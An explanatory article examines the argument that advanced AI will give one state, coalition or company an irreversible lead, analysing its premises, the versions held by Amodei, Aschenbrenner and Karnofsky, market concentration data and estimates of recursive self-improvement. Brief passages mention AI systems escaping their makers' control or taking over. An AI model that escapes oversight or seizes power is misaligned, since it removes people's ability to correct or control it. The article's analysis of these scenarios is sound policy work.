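# The argument that AI power will inevitably concentrate, so a trustworthy actor must win

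## The argument, its five premises and its main versions

Some people in debates about AI strategy argue that advanced AI will eventually give a single company, state or coalition a lead that its rivals cannot undo. They see little point in trying to distribute the technology widely, and would rather make sure that the right actor gets that lead, whether it is a democracy, an alliance of democracies, or a company that takes the dangers of AI seriously. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has defended a version of this argument since 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, presented a more military-focused version in a series of essays, also in 2024.

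Outsiders have various names for the view, including "the dominance doctrine", which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They contrast it with the rival expectations that humanity will lose control of the most advanced AI, and that AI will replace a great deal of human work without overturning states or markets. They add that many experts hedge between these positions. Max Tegmark, a physicist and critic of the strategy, describes its adherents as one of two camps in the AI safety community. He says they believe superintelligence is inevitable, so their own in-group had better build it.

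Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most of the tasks people do. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human minds in every domain or, on some definitions, all of humanity together. Amodei instead uses the term "powerful AI", which he defines more concretely as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He also calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

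A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls the kind of world that might follow a singleton, in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The leader is whoever has the best AI at a given time. It becomes a winner, even short of a singleton, if rivals can no longer undo its lead. Much of the dispute is about whether and how leaders become winners.

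### The five premises

Supporters rarely set the argument out step by step. In order, it runs:

1. Scale. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, costs so much to build that few can do it. Returns to scale, the tendency of the largest developer to get more capability or profit per dollar than smaller ones, keep the number low.
2. Self-improvement. AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, so a small lead grows by itself.
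3. Conversion. A large lead in AI becomes power over rivals, up to a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Inevitability. Nobody can prevent this, so someone will win.
5. Trust. People can identify a trustworthy actor in advance, help it to win, and rely on it afterwards.

Supporters conclude that the aim should be for a trustworthy actor to win. On this view, dispersal looks futile or even dangerous. Dispersal means any strategy that spreads advanced AI, or control over it, among many actors that can check one another.

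The scale premise starts from compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run AI models. In *IV. The Project* (2024), Aschenbrenner expects a leading computing cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the best algorithms to stay secret. He thinks this leaves two or three leading players rather than a wide community of developers.

Self-improvement does the most to turn a leader into a winner, and Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning. While people do the research, the supply of human expertise limits how fast anyone can go. Once AI systems do most of it, the pace depends on how good the best available systems are at research. The leader has the best systems, so it moves faster and builds even better ones, and its lead grows at an increasing rate. This process is called recursive self-improvement. If it sustained and accelerated itself, the very fast progress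 that followed would be an intelligence explosion. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow the process, though AI might ease them, for instance by designing more efficient chips.

To defend the conversion premise, supporters argue that such systems could invent new weapons, disable an enemy's means of retaliation through cyberattacks, steer huge swarms of drones, and multiply factory output. A state with all of these capabilities might stop every other AI programme by threat or force, which would make its position permanent.

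The conclusion needs all five steps. If scale fails but the others hold, an intelligence explosion could begin in any of many places, and nobody could identify the winner beforehand or help it win. Without self-improvement, the leader has only the kind of lead that big firms often have, and it must keep outspending its rivals. If conversion fails, an AI company becomes extremely rich and poses a hard problem for competition authorities, but it does not rule the world. The claim that there is no better option depends on inevitability. Without that premise, a treaty or a slowdown is an option again and has to be weighed against the risks of a race.

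The premise about trust differs from the other four, which are predictions about technology and politics. Someone who accepts all four but thinks no actor deserves to dominate could draw the opposite conclusion, that almost any alternative is worth trying, including expensive attempts at delay that are unlikely to succeed.

The conversion premise also assumes that the leader keeps control of its own AI systems, because otherwise its lead would not give it power. Amadori and colleagues think this assumption separates the dominance doctrine from the belief that superintelligence will escape its makers' control. On that second view, no human wins the race, and it makes little difference who comes first.

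Doubts about the individual premises also add up quickly. Someone who gave each premise a four-in-five chance, and treated the five as independent, would give the whole argument about a one-in-three chance. The premises are not independent (a violent intelligence explosion would make conversion much easier, for example), so the figure is only an illustration. Defenders can also reply that they don't need certainty, because a one-in-three chance of permanent domination by a hostile state is enough to act on. As Amadori and colleagues observe, the people who want a coalition of democracies to win do not confidently predict that it will. They think winning is urgent because they take China to be a serious contender.

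### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is mostly about the good AI could do in areas such as medicine and economic development, but its chapter on peace and governance is less optimistic. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to inherently favour democracy, and he worries that it will help autocrats by improving propaganda and surveillance. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to avoid defeat and to limit abuses inside authoritarian countries.

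He calls his proposal an entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would then use that advantage to achieve military superiority and to offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supports the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Amodei models this offer on Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more states accepted, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the contest and taking the deal.

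Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy had no serious competitor. He expects the coalition to win the information war, partly by supplying AI services that autocracies cannot block. Free information and rising prosperity would then lead to democracy, he expects, without the coalition imposing elections by force. He acknowledges that the plan would take extraordinarily wise decisions about when to use threats and when to offer benefits.

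Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a 38-page essay published in January, is darker than the first essay. It catalogues dangers and states several of the five premises more openly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced it as a sequel. On self-improvement, Amodei writes that AI already produces much of the code at Anthropic and that each generation of models can help build the next. The leader could therefore gain a "runaway advantage", pulling further ahead and becoming difficult to catch. On conversion, he compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice, and he is not sure that nuclear weapons would still deter the stronger side.

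Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company holds back, others will build the same thing nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement on them. He does think it is possible to deny autocracies chips for a few years and use that time to build AI more carefully. These claims concern the arrival of powerful AI and do not show that a single actor must end up on top. Amodei himself treats a balance between several AI powers as possible but grim, because each might repress its own population without being able to conquer the rest.

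He is much more guarded about trust than the first essay might suggest. He ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large datacenters, and then AI companies, including his own. He argues that democracies need AI to defend themselves, but that it takes so few people to operate that a government could get around the safeguards that normally keep armies and intelligence services from turning on citizens. He compares the democracies to an immune system, which protects the body and sometimes attacks it. He would therefore let them use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them resemble their autocratic adversaries, and he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely.

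Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) softens the coalition somewhat. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit any state that met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei also worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and he wants checks on both. The winner he hopes for would therefore be constrained from the start and eventually include the whole world.

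The most concrete version of the argument comes from his company, Anthropic, whose *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures for the competition between the United States and China. In the first, Washington tightens its export controls on chips and cuts off distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to reproduce part of its ability cheaply. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, compared with a lead that Anthropic estimated at several months or more at the time of writing. Democracies use the time to set the rules for AI and to bargain with Beijing from a position of strength. In the second, Washington does nothing, Chinese models nearly catch up, and cheap Chinese systems spread across much of the world.

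Yet the same paper expects a continuing contest for advantage, not a race that someone wins once and for all. Anthropic writes that calling the competition a race gives "the false impression that there is a finish line." The paper lists four fronts in that contest: the quality of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. It also concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. This is a real qualification of conversion, because having the best AI does not by itself settle who has the most power.

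### A national project

Aschenbrenner's version is starker. Fortune (2025) reports that he meant his essays as a counterpart to the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert the American elite to the Soviet threat. He has since gone on to run a hedge fund that invests in AI. *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), the chapter most relevant here, starts from the claim that superintelligence will give whoever leads on it complete military dominance. He thinks a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the technological gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when a hundred-hour ground war destroyed one of the world's largest armies. In a fast intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough. He expects the advantage to hold even against a rival with nuclear weapons.

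Aschenbrenner argues that AI power will inevitably concentrate because an AI treaty would not hold. In the 1980s Washington and Moscow could cut their arsenals deeply because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither side could gain much by cheating. But if being months ahead in AI is decisive, either side could win outright with a secret crash programme. Both would know this, and the agreement would collapse under suspicion. He regards a lead by an alliance of democracies as the main hope and perhaps the only one.

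He wants the lead partly for safety, a reason that summaries of his position tend to leave out. A side that is two years ahead can use some of that margin, for instance to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion and check that it can still control its systems. He thinks a side only two months ahead would almost certainly rush through. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he thinks it should offer China and other adversaries a settlement. The United States would not interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept limits on building their own. His model is again nuclear policy, specifically the bargain in which states gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology, with American military power in the background.

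Aschenbrenner is emphatic that a company should not hold this power. He predicts that the US government will have taken charge by 2027 or 2028, probably through a joint venture in which the leading developers merge more or less voluntarily and allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea take part. He sees the alternative as a private chief executive with the means to overthrow the state. He argues that courts, constitutional limits and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test.

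The strongest part of this argument about trust is the comparison, which shows why one might prefer a constitutional government to an unaccountable executive. It does not establish whether the same institutions could restrain a government that no longer needs soldiers or officials to carry out its orders, as Aschenbrenner partly admits. He writes of a terrible temptation to use superintelligence to crush dissent, and hopes that the wisdom of the American founders will prevail over it. He also says he believes in democracy because he does not know which values are right, so societies need competition and ways to correct their errors. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with a strategy that ends with one side beyond challenge.

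Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast that a government project will come, and that the open question is whether it will be any good. Others have turned the idea into a recommendation. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Much of the report is about how hard it would be to secure such a project against Chinese espionage.

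### A safety-minded company at the frontier

In the third version, the trustworthy actor is a company, and winning would involve less than in the other versions. Its clearest defender is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. He set out the underlying dilemma in *Racing through a minefield* (2022): a developer that moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, and one that moves too slowly may leave the field to somebody less careful.

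In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky defended working for a company that tries to stay at the front of AI development. He thinks too many people in the industry do not believe in the dangers, or do not care about them, and have no wish to slow down. He therefore rejects the view of many critics that all the developers would like to go slower and speed up only because the others do, so that anyone who joins the race makes matters worse. If Anthropic withdrew, he argues, its competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. If everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow slightly for lack of talent, and that the world would on balance be worse off.

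The benefits Karnofsky described to Wiblin come from being a credible competitor, and he gave no plan for ruling anything after winning. The main benefit is the chance to develop safety measures cheap enough that other companies adopt them too. He compared this to the campaign for cage-free eggs, in which a handful of protesters could often get a pledge from a grocery chain while legislation made no progress. He also imagined several responsible companies whose AI systems would detect and counter rogue ones. He said that reducing the risk to a low level would require government rules that bind everyone.

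The main reason for caution about this testimony is that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, and he told Wiblin that he was not exactly a neutral party. He also said that Anthropic's balance between competing and putting safety first might not last. The interview offers only his judgement of the people involved as evidence on whether rivals would ease off if one careful company left.

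### The strong claim and the weak claim

Two different claims appear in these texts. The strong claim is that a single winner is unavoidable, so people can influence only who it will be. The weak claim is that leads in AI matter, and that it is better for democracies to hold them than for autocracies to. Writers differ in how much of the strong claim they accept.

| Premise | Amodei and Anthropic | Aschenbrenner | Karnofsky, to Wiblin |
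|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Accept it; chips are the main bottleneck | Accepts it; two or three leading players | Assumes it, since some safety work needs a frontier company |
| Self-improvement | Accept it as a serious risk of runaway advantage | Accepts it in full | Expects very rapid progress but does not build his case on it |
| Conversion | Accept it, with adoption and distribution counting too | Accepts it, even against nuclear powers | Worries more about AI systems taking over than about a human winner |
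| Inevitability | Of powerful AI, yes; of a final victor, no | Very nearly; treaties would be unstable | Others will race whatever one company does |
| Trust | Conditional, with limits on governments and companies | In American institutions, not in companies | In a careful company for now, with binding rules still needed |

Only Aschenbrenner comes close to the strong claim. Karnofsky holds something like the weak claim applied to companies. Amodei and Anthropic are harder to place. *2028* denies that there is a finish line, which fits the weak claim, but it also describes locking in a lead and a compute advantage that compounds into a durable one. These positions can be consistent, since an advantage may last for years without becoming final. Still, much of the urgency, the sense that the window is closing and decisions are due this year, comes from the possibility that whoever falls behind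 will stay behind.

The difference matters for policy because the weak claim is much easier to defend but supports much less. It can hold even if one or two premises fail. For example, if followers catch up within a year, that may still be long enough to repair vulnerable software or agree on safety standards. The weak claim gives a reason for export controls and better security at AI companies. But it doesn't justify rejecting dispersal, because democracies could lead in AI while power stayed widely spread among and within them. Rejecting dispersal requires the strong claim and all five premises.

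In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the coalition strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethics or geopolitical preferences. Critics mainly reply that believing in an inevitable winner helps create the predicted race, that capability spreads from leaders to followers faster than the argument's proponents assume, and that an actor that was trustworthy while rivals could check it may change once nobody can.

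## Returns to scale and the number of frontier developers

The scale premise is that only a few developers can afford frontier AI. The reasoning behind it is ordinary economics, similar to the explanation for why a town has only one water company.

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. After that, each answer costs only the computing time needed to produce it. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for large AI models, also identify a smaller fixed cost for adapting a model to a particular line of work. One model can edit text, plan a holiday and look for errors in code, so its developer can spread the training cost over many industries as well as many users.

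A successful model may also help its maker build the next one. Its revenue pays for more compute, its users supply training data, and if it programs well, it speeds up the maker's research (the subject of the self-improvement premise). Economists disagree about how much the data matters. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which the market tips towards monopoly once the feedback from data passes a threshold, and suggests that newer training methods are pushing the industry past it. Korinek and Vipra doubt that user data is the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that followers can benefit more from data than the leader if each extra batch is worth much less than the last. The feedback from revenue is also weaker than it looks, because a follower with rich investors or a profitable parent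 company can buy compute without first winning customers.

### What a natural monopoly would take

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms could. Suppose training a model costs F and each unit of use costs c. One firm can supply a total quantity Q for F + cQ, while two firms with equivalent models would together spend 2F + cQ to supply the same quantity, because each has to pay for training.

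By this test, any industry with a fixed cost and steady running costs is a natural monopoly, so meeting the definition shows little about how many firms can survive. That depends on whether a second firm can earn back its F. For AI to have room for only one developer, training would have to cost a large share of all the profit in the market, and customers would have to regard competing models as close substitutes. The leader would also need enough chips to serve everyone, because any customers it turned away would keep its rivals in business. And large buyers, including governments, would have to accept depending on a single supplier.

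Korinek and Vipra have become less confident that the market will settle on one or a few producers. Their first draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), suggested that it might, but it appeared when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, they had counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. They still saw rising training costs as a growing force towards natural monopoly, but the market was growing too, and they could not say whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

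### An illustrative calculation

That comparison matters because only a limited number of developers can cover their costs. The maximum is the gross profit of the whole market (revenue minus the cost of running the models for customers) divided by the fixed cost of staying at the frontier for a year.

The figures below are invented. Gross profit starts at $75 billion and doubles each year, while the fixed cost starts at $10 billion and triples each year.

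| Year | Fixed cost per developer | Gross profit in the whole market | Most developers that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10bn | $75bn | 7 |
| 1 | $30bn | $150bn | 5 |
| 2 | $90bn | $300bn | 3 |
| 3 | $270bn | $600bn | 2 |
| 4 | $810bn | $1,200bn | 1 |
| 5 | $2,430bn | $2,400bn | 0 |

With the growth rates swapped, so that profit triples and cost only doubles, there would be room for 25 developers after three years.

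The last row of the table shows a problem with simply extending the trend. At these growth rates, only one developer survives in year four and none in year five, when even a monopolist could not recover its costs. Developers would presumably stop tripling their budgets long before then, because training costs are partly a choice and companies spend according to what they expect to earn. This also weakens the more optimistic case, since a bigger market may lead each developer to spend more, leaving no room for extra firms.

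The true number can be well below the limit. If the leader took half of the $75 billion, the rest would support at most three others, making four developers in all. Price competition could reduce the number further. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models an extreme case in which any of several providers can pay to develop the same technology, and those that enter then compete on price. Two entrants would drive the price down until neither made a profit on sales, so neither would recover its development cost. Providers expect this, so at most one enters, however large the market is. The result depends on the products being identical and on firms setting prices after they see who has entered.

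The number can also be above the limit for years, if investors, a parent company or a government cover the losses.

### Costs and revenue up to 2026

Training costs have risen fast. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and a long-run trend in which spending on compute for frontier systems roughly triples each year. At that rate, the figure for 2026 would be nearly $4 billion. Konwinski similarly writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the full cost of a new frontier model is now in the billions. He wants a large, publicly supported research commons to keep the frontier open, but concedes that it could not match the budgets of the biggest companies.

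Forecasts of frontier training costs at the end of the decade differ enormously. Korinek and Vipra note that extending past trends leads to models costing a trillion dollars. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which frontier training runs cost $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. It assumes that compute per run grows about 2.5-fold a year and that expensive memory chips slow the fall in hardware prices. In the same scenario, the cost of reproducing older but good enough models falls towards $5 million, which leaves frontier developers selling to the minority of customers who need the best. That would reduce the profit available to pay for frontier training, even if AI as a whole were booming.

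The best recent figures on revenue come from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 to prepare for a stock-market listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about 14 times as much as in the same period of 2025. Second-quarter revenue was nearly 15 times its level a year earlier, while spending on compute and infrastructure was four times as high. The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that compute spending fell from 201% to 55% of revenue in a year. At Anthropic, revenue therefore grew faster than cost, the reverse of the pattern in the table.

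These figures cover only one company, and some of its growth may have come at the expense of rivals. They also do not isolate the fixed cost, because its compute bill combines training with serving customers. Growth has also slowed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. He thinks Anthropic had a difficult quarter partly because customers disliked some of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's. If he is right, customers still switch readily when quality changes.

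The figures for the previous year were very different. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025 and took in $4.6 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays leaked accounts that put OpenAI's revenue at about $13 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Investors were funding more frontier developers than customer revenue alone could have supported.

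Developers now commit to spending years ahead. Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a report Mowshowitz quotes, and it cannot cancel most of these contracts. A New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express reaches $807 billion when it includes chips, data centres and conditional agreements. Commitments on this scale deter newcomers and also make incumbents slow to leave, since a company that has already committed to pay for computing capacity has a strong incentive to cut its prices to keep that capacity in use. In a downturn, such price cuts could bankrupt the weaker developers or keep all of them competing at a loss.

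### Entry, exit and turnover

Rich companies have reached the frontier quickly. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI, founded by Elon Musk in March 2023, had one of the top three models within 17 months. They describe Meta as a latecomer whose first Llama model, released in 2023, was clearly behind the best. But in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models on a range of tests, ranked Meta third among developers, after Anthropic and OpenAI. Smaller companies have fared worse. In 2024, Microsoft struck a deal with Inflection AI, Amazon with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. These deals were effectively takeovers, and Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was a major reason for them.

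The lead in model quality has changed often. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one index and records which model was on top at any time. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, including Claude 3 Opus. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

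Epoch AI's count tracks changes in the top model, not the top company, though people often cite it as evidence that no company can hold a lead. When OpenAI replaces its own model at the top, that counts as a change. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI led from August 2025 to June 2026 except for about three weeks, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. Epoch also counts a new leader whenever a model beats the top score, even if the difference is within the margin of error. Short spells at the top partly reflect how often companies release new models.

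The same table offers better evidence against a single winner, because the competitors are close together. In June 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's 161.0, a gap too small to be meaningful. Seven developers, three of them Chinese, had a model that scored higher than GPT-5, which had been the leader only ten months earlier.

Market shares have also spread out. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for AI services, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to about 2,090 three years later. A monopoly would score 10,000, and the fall is roughly equivalent to going from two equal firms to five. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The study calls the new level moderately concentrated, but the 2023 US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the four largest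 firms still held 81% of the market. The trend is away from monopoly and towards oligopoly, in which a few firms dominate.

### Chips and data centres

The industries that supply AI developers are much more concentrated than AI development. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in early 2024. They add that several companies in chip fabrication and fabrication equipment are also close to monopolists. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have designed their own chips, which gives large developers some choice.

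A monopoly in chips does not by itself produce a monopoly in AI. Nvidia does best when several rich customers bid against one another, and a single surviving developer could bargain its prices down. In the calculation above, an expensive supplier raises the fixed cost and takes some of developers' profit, so fewer developers can survive, but no particular developer is favoured. The chip bottleneck matters more to the coalition version of the argument, because a government that controls it can exclude all of a rival country's developers at once.

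The danger to competition is greater when suppliers build AI models themselves. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Hindustan Times reports that they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Anthropic also rents compute from SpaceX's xAI division, a direct competitor, in a deal worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. PitchBook (2026) notes that either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice and estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic could afford that, but it would need another supplier with enough spare capacity.

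*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) formally models the incentive to cut rivals off. A company controls the infrastructure for running AI and also sells an application that uses it. If it gives rival applications worse service, it can win their customers, but it loses the fees those rivals would have paid. Sabotage becomes more attractive as the profit margin on the company's own application rises, and less attractive when fees are high or when bad service drives many rivals away. This trade-off suggests that cloud companies may stop supplying competitors once owning the best AI is worth much more than renting out compute. But one cloud company acting alone could not eliminate a developer with several suppliers, because the developer could switch to another. If all the cloud companies refused to supply outsiders, the likely survivors would be the cloud companies themselves, of which there are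 several.

### Why defenders discount past turnover

Supporters of the argument can accept nearly all of this and still expect a single winner. The record up to 2026 comes from a period when a frontier model cost at most a few billion dollars and people directed most of the research. Korinek and Vipra describe a precedent in digital platforms, many of which went through years of fierce, loss-making competition before one or a few survivors took the market. On this view, frequent changes of leader are normal in the early stage of a market that later becomes a monopoly.

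Korinek and Vipra point out a weakness in the comparison with platforms. People join a social network because others are already on it, whereas one person's use of a chatbot does little for another user. Without that effect, the prediction depends mostly on cost growing faster than profit for several years. In the example, a tenfold rise in the fixed cost to $100 billion leaves room for three developers if profit grows fivefold, and for all seven if profit also grows tenfold.

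The other reply is harder to answer with market data. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the first project to automate AI research might pull far enough ahead to gain a lasting advantage. It adds that companies already use some models they have not released, so public rankings could miss such a lead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's plan centres on automating its own research and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. But 80,000 Hours also describes the opposite possibility, in which progress depends less on expensive training and more on the computing power a model uses while answering, and the number of frontier companies grows sharply.

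This reply gives up a good deal, because it leaves returns to scale to decide only who gets to compete.

The step from a few developers to one is also harder than the steps before it, because profit is no longer the only consideration. Supporters of the argument say that advanced AI will decide which states are secure. If governments believe them, neither the United States nor China will let its last frontier developer close for being unprofitable. Korinek and Vipra report how much states were already willing to spend on chips by 2024: more than $50 billion in the United States, €43 billion in the European Union, and $47.5 billion in the latest Chinese fund. Similar subsidies could keep at least one developer in business in both the United States and China long after an ordinary market would have had room for only one.

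Even a true commercial monopolist would not yet have won, because governments could regulate it as they regulate electricity suppliers. *All Watched Over*, a 2026 essay by an AI safety researcher, accepts that bigger systems will be more intelligent and that only a few parties may be able to afford them, but it leaves people, institutions and legislators to decide who has access to them. A monopolist could take that decision away from them only if it could safely refuse to sell and then defy the state where its data centres are.

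## How self-improving AI could turn a small lead into a large one

Returns to scale may explain why only a few developers can stay at the frontier. Self-improvement is the argument's explanation for how one of them would then pull away from the rest. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work would design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but economists and philosophers have since found several ways it might not.

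### The loop step by step

AI improves when developers use more computing power or when they find better software, which includes the design of the model, the way they train it, the data, and the tools around it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, hold the number of chips fixed and ask what software alone could do. The loop then runs as follows:

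1. AI systems become able to do all the research that people at an AI company now do.
2. They find algorithms that get the same performance from less computing power.
3. The same chips can now run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.
4. This stronger workforce finds the next improvement sooner.

Eth and Davidson expect that, soon after reaching the first step, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Progress would jump to a faster pace. Because researchers tend to pick the easy ideas first, the remaining work would get harder, and progress would keep accelerating only if the workforce grew faster than the difficulty.

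Forethought's researchers express this contest as a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. If r is 1, each efficiency doubling takes twice as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers finish it in the same time. If r is 2, the work grows by only about 40% while the workforce doubles, so each efficiency doubling takes less time than the last. If r is 0.5, the work quadruples, so each efficiency doubling takes twice as long as the last.

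| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Both are hard to measure. For language models, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. This estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run. A rougher analysis suggests that the cost of running a model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency. They think this outpaces the growth in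 research effort, so they conclude that r is probably above 1.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates were very uncertain and fell on both sides of 1, with much of the probability above it. They argue that the available data on research inputs and outputs are too poor to settle whether r exceeds 1, and that experiments are needed.

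In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which puts r at 1, right on the threshold. But the studies they collect disagree about how fast efficiency has grown. One finds 2.5-fold growth a year for the first stage of training at frontier scale, and another finds tenfold growth a year for the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, these rates imply values of r from 0.8, at which the loop fades, to 2.1, at which it accelerates rapidly.

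More elaborate forecasts have the same uncertainty. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) complained that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses from five AI company employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make such numbers look like evidence.

### Time lag and capability ratio

None of these estimates is directly about a lead. Cunningham and colleagues model one developer's progress. They mention rivals only when discussing possible consequences, warning that small differences in technical skill could produce large gaps in capability and power. Two measures of a lead help explain how. The time lag is how many months the follower is behind, and the capability ratio is how many times more capable the leader is at a given moment.

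If both developers are on the same path, the ratio is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. A follower four months behind therefore faces very different ratios depending on how fast the technology is moving:

| Capability doubles every | Ratio at a 4-month lag | Ratio at a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 8 |
| 1 month | 16 | 4,096 |

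The follower in the first column makes the same discoveries as the leader, in the same order and at the same intervals, and is never more than four months late. But as progress speeds up, the leader goes from being a quarter more capable than the follower to sixteen times more capable. This is the strongest form of the self-improvement premise, because the leader only needs to reach the fast period first, without having better staff or luck.

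The middle row is close to the pace of recent years. One measure of capability is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. At those rates, effective compute doubles in a little under four months, so a four-month lag corresponds to a ratio of somewhat over 2. A ratio of 16 would require progress about three times as fast.

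A ratio of 16 in effective compute is worth about 18 points on Epoch AI's capability index, since Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and its successor Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart. A follower that far behind would be competing with something like a February 2025 model against a 2026 one. That is a serious handicap for a company selling AI, and it might be dangerous in a conflict, though how dangerous depends on the conversion premise.

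The ratio can also shrink even if the follower doesn't speed up. If the leader reaches a plateau, a follower on the same path reaches it four months later and the ratio returns to 1. The leader then keeps an advantage only if it used its period of great superiority to gain something permanent.

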